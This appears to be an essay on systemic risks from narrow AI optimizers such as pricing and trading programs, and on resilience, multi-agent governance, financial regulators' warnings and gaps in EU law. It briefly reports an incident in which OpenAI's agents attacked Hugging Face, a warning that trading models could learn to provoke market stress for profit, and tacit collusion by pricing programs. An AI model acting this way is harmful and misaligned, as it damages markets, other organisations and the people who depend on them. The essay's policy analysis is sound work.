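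To reverse a harm, people also have to agree on its cause. After a crash involving a self-driving car, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. Cruise, which put self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies faced no similar penalty for their recommendation algorithms, because researchers still dispute how much harm these do, and regulators were slow to act. Petrol pricing software and hospital billing programs are more like social media. A driver who overpays by three cents a litre can't tell whether the software, the oil price or the station's rent is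 responsible.

### Resilience and the ability to manage without

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to uncertainty about AI's risks with resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They doubt that anyone can identify most of these risks before people use AI, so they would prepare to limit the damage. Their proposals include early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and competition among both AI companies and regulators. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because products built on the same model share its weaknesses. Similarly, worms spread rapidly in the 2000s among computers that all ran Microsoft Windows.

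In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to cause serious systemic harms, such as greater inequality and less trust, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They think so largely because they expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. Slow adoption gives little reassurance about narrow optimizers, which are already widely used. A survey they co-wrote covered about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and most used statistical methods that are decades old.

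Richard Ngo made an argument in 2026 that challenges the second expectation. He holds that economic reasoning captures short-term gains from efficiency but tends to miss the value of autonomy, which he roughly defines as the ability to survive and carry out one's plans even when others turn hostile. One of his examples is free trade. American companies saved money by moving manufacturing abroad, and now most of the country's military supply chains depend on Chinese production. The savings were easy to measure, but the lost autonomy would matter only in a war or another emergency. Ngo also thinks the idea that advanced AI will come as separate services relies too heavily on economics, though he says little about why.

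Applied to narrow systems, his argument implies that adopting reliable software can be harder to reverse than adopting unreliable software. An owner whose program fails every month keeps staff who can do the job by hand, but lets them go if it fails only once in ten years. Market pressure removes bad programs, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it also removes the alternatives to good ones, so the dependency that Clarke described could develop without any program resisting change.

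Ngo's argument does not show that the drawbacks of efficiency usually outweigh its benefits. He acknowledges that mutual dependence can prevent conflict by making it damaging to both sides. One reader replied that a country can pay for spare industrial capacity directly and still trade freely. A hospital could likewise use the best program available and pay some staff to stay in practice without it. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are compatible with this, but somebody has to fund them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming", and suggest this is partly because resilience requires many agencies to act together.

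### Why testing each program is not enough

Tests of a single program hold the rest of the world fixed or replay past data, but once the program is in use, other programs respond to it. Testing every combination becomes impossible as the number of programs grows. If 20 programs can each run in three modes, testing them separately takes 60 tests, but there are almost 3.5 billion combinations of modes.

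In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about agents built on language models. They argue that some failures cannot be reduced to faults in individual agents, so organizations have to govern the interacting system as a whole. Much of their framework does not depend on an agent's ability to plan, so it may also apply to narrow systems, although they do not claim this. They distinguish measures that prevent a failure, measures that limit the damage once it has begun, and checks that both kinds work. For a trading program, these could be a minimum selling price, a market halt, and a yearly test that every firm's computers receive the message to stop.

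They also sort systems by who governs them, which largely determines who can make repairs. Narrow optimizers fit the same scheme:

| Who governs the programs | Example | Who can repair a bad interaction |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | Alibaba's ordering programs for its own warehouses | The company |
| Several organizations under shared rules | Trading programs on American stock exchanges | The exchanges together, or their regulator |
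| No common authority over how they interact | Pricing programs at rival petrol stations | Nobody, unless a government steps in |

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions it needs, not letting the same agent propose and approve an important action, keeping records, and checking suppliers. Organizations already use these measures to manage people. They are cheap and would work for a pricing program. For example, the program could propose a price increase of more than 20%, but a person or a separate program would have to approve it.

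### Remedies for bad interactions

System-wide tests are the most direct remedy. When American exchanges prepared a joint test in 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. Each plan might have worked alone, but the differences could have caused confusion that morning. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month the circuit breaker halted trading four times. In a more ambitious exercise from 2023 to 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock, then worked out the combined effect. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which testing one firm could not have revealed. Such exercises take many months and depend on firms predicting their own behaviour. Testing their actual programs together in a simulated market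 would be more informative, but firms would have to share valuable code with a regulator.

Using a variety of models reduces the chance that all of them fail together. The evidence for this comes mostly from simulations, such as those in which mixed ordering programs dampened the bullwhip effect. Building and checking several models costs money, and some will be less accurate than the best one. Variety can also do harm when systems need to coordinate. In 2010, for example, trading slowed on one exchange while others carried on, and the 2019 test preparations revealed a similar mismatch. Firms should therefore differ in how they forecast prices or judge applicants, but share rules for when to stop and how to restart.

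Incident reporting lets people learn from failures elsewhere, but companies have reasons to keep quiet. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the European Union's reporting duty has important limitations, and argues that regulators should interpret it broadly enough to cover events like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Interaction failures are even easier to miss, because if every program did its job, no company has a malfunction to report. Narayanan and Kapoor add that one existing database of AI incidents relies on news stories, which are a biased sample. For narrow systems, it would help to require reports of unusual outcomes, such as a price that doubles within a day, whether or not anything broke. The main drawbacks would be false alarms and the need for staff to compare reports from different companies.

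Deliberate delays loosen the coupling between systems. The American exchange IEX holds up incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, so that faster traders can't exploit prices it has not yet updated. This protects some traders from others, but people need a halt of several minutes to think. Evidence from March 2020 suggests that such a halt can help, while China's experience shows that a badly designed one can make things worse. Delays also have drawbacks on ordinary days. In an electricity network, waiting 15 minutes to respond to a fault would cause the blackout that the response was meant to prevent.

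Manual fallback means keeping people who can do the job without the program. The Chicago futures exchange still relied on it in March 2020, when staff halted futures trading by hand after hearing about each stock market halt on a conference call. This worked but took about a minute. Some of the 4,400 contracts traded late over the four halts changed hands during that delay. On 24 August 2015, the New York exchange's partly manual opening was slow enough to leave the market index out of date. People are a poor backup if the rest of the system keeps running at full speed while they work, so manual fallback also needs a way to slow everything else down.

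Maintaining a fallback can also look too expensive to each organization. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $200,000 a year to keep staff trained to work without its scheduling program. Each year, the program has a 2% chance of a long outage that would cost the hospital $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the training doesn't seem worth it. But if every hospital in the region uses the same supplier, an outage will hit them all at once and none can take the others' patients. If that raises the cost to $15 million per hospital, the expected loss is $300,000 a year, which is more than the training costs. A hospital can't see this from its own records. A regulator that knows which supplier everyone uses could require the training or pay for it.

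### What financial authorities have said

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, named four main concerns about AI in finance: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together because firms use similar models, cyberattacks, and models that are hard to check. In October 2025 it found that financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked consistent data. Regulators can't tell how varied firms' models are unless they know which firms use which models.

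In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to improve risk management and make markets more liquid in normal times, but also to speed up trading and make markets more volatile under stress. It recommended that regulators review their circuit breakers and the rules on how much money traders must put down to cover possible losses.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models could take similar positions and all sell in a crisis, and that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. The second would be much worse than the crash of 2010, in which no program gained by causing a panic. It wouldn't require a general agent, since a program could learn by trial and error that a certain pattern of orders tends to precede large price swings. But the committee presented it only as a possibility.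 In a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

### What European law means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the European market or matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely through products built on those models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

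Under this definition, a petrol-pricing program cannot pose a systemic risk even if every station in Europe installs it. The Act does regulate some narrow systems as "high-risk", including safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, and software that scores people's creditworthiness. But most of the duties apply to a single system and the companies that make or use it. A lender can show that its scoring model meets the requirements without knowing that nine other lenders use the same one.

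Other laws cover parts of the gap. European financial rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and require exchanges to be able to halt trading. Competition law forbids agreements between rivals but may not cover tacit collusion. The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risks" and requires the largest online platforms to assess them, including those from their recommendation algorithms. A news feed can therefore pose a systemic risk under one European law but not the other.

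Dividing oversight by sector makes sense because energy regulators understand power grids and financial regulators understand exchanges, but it works less well when a problem spreads from one sector to another. In the electricity price bubble that Darius and colleagues imagined, the appliances, the trading programs and the news reports could each fall under a different authority. Each authority could find that everything it supervises is working properly, and none would have the records needed to trace the loop across sectors.
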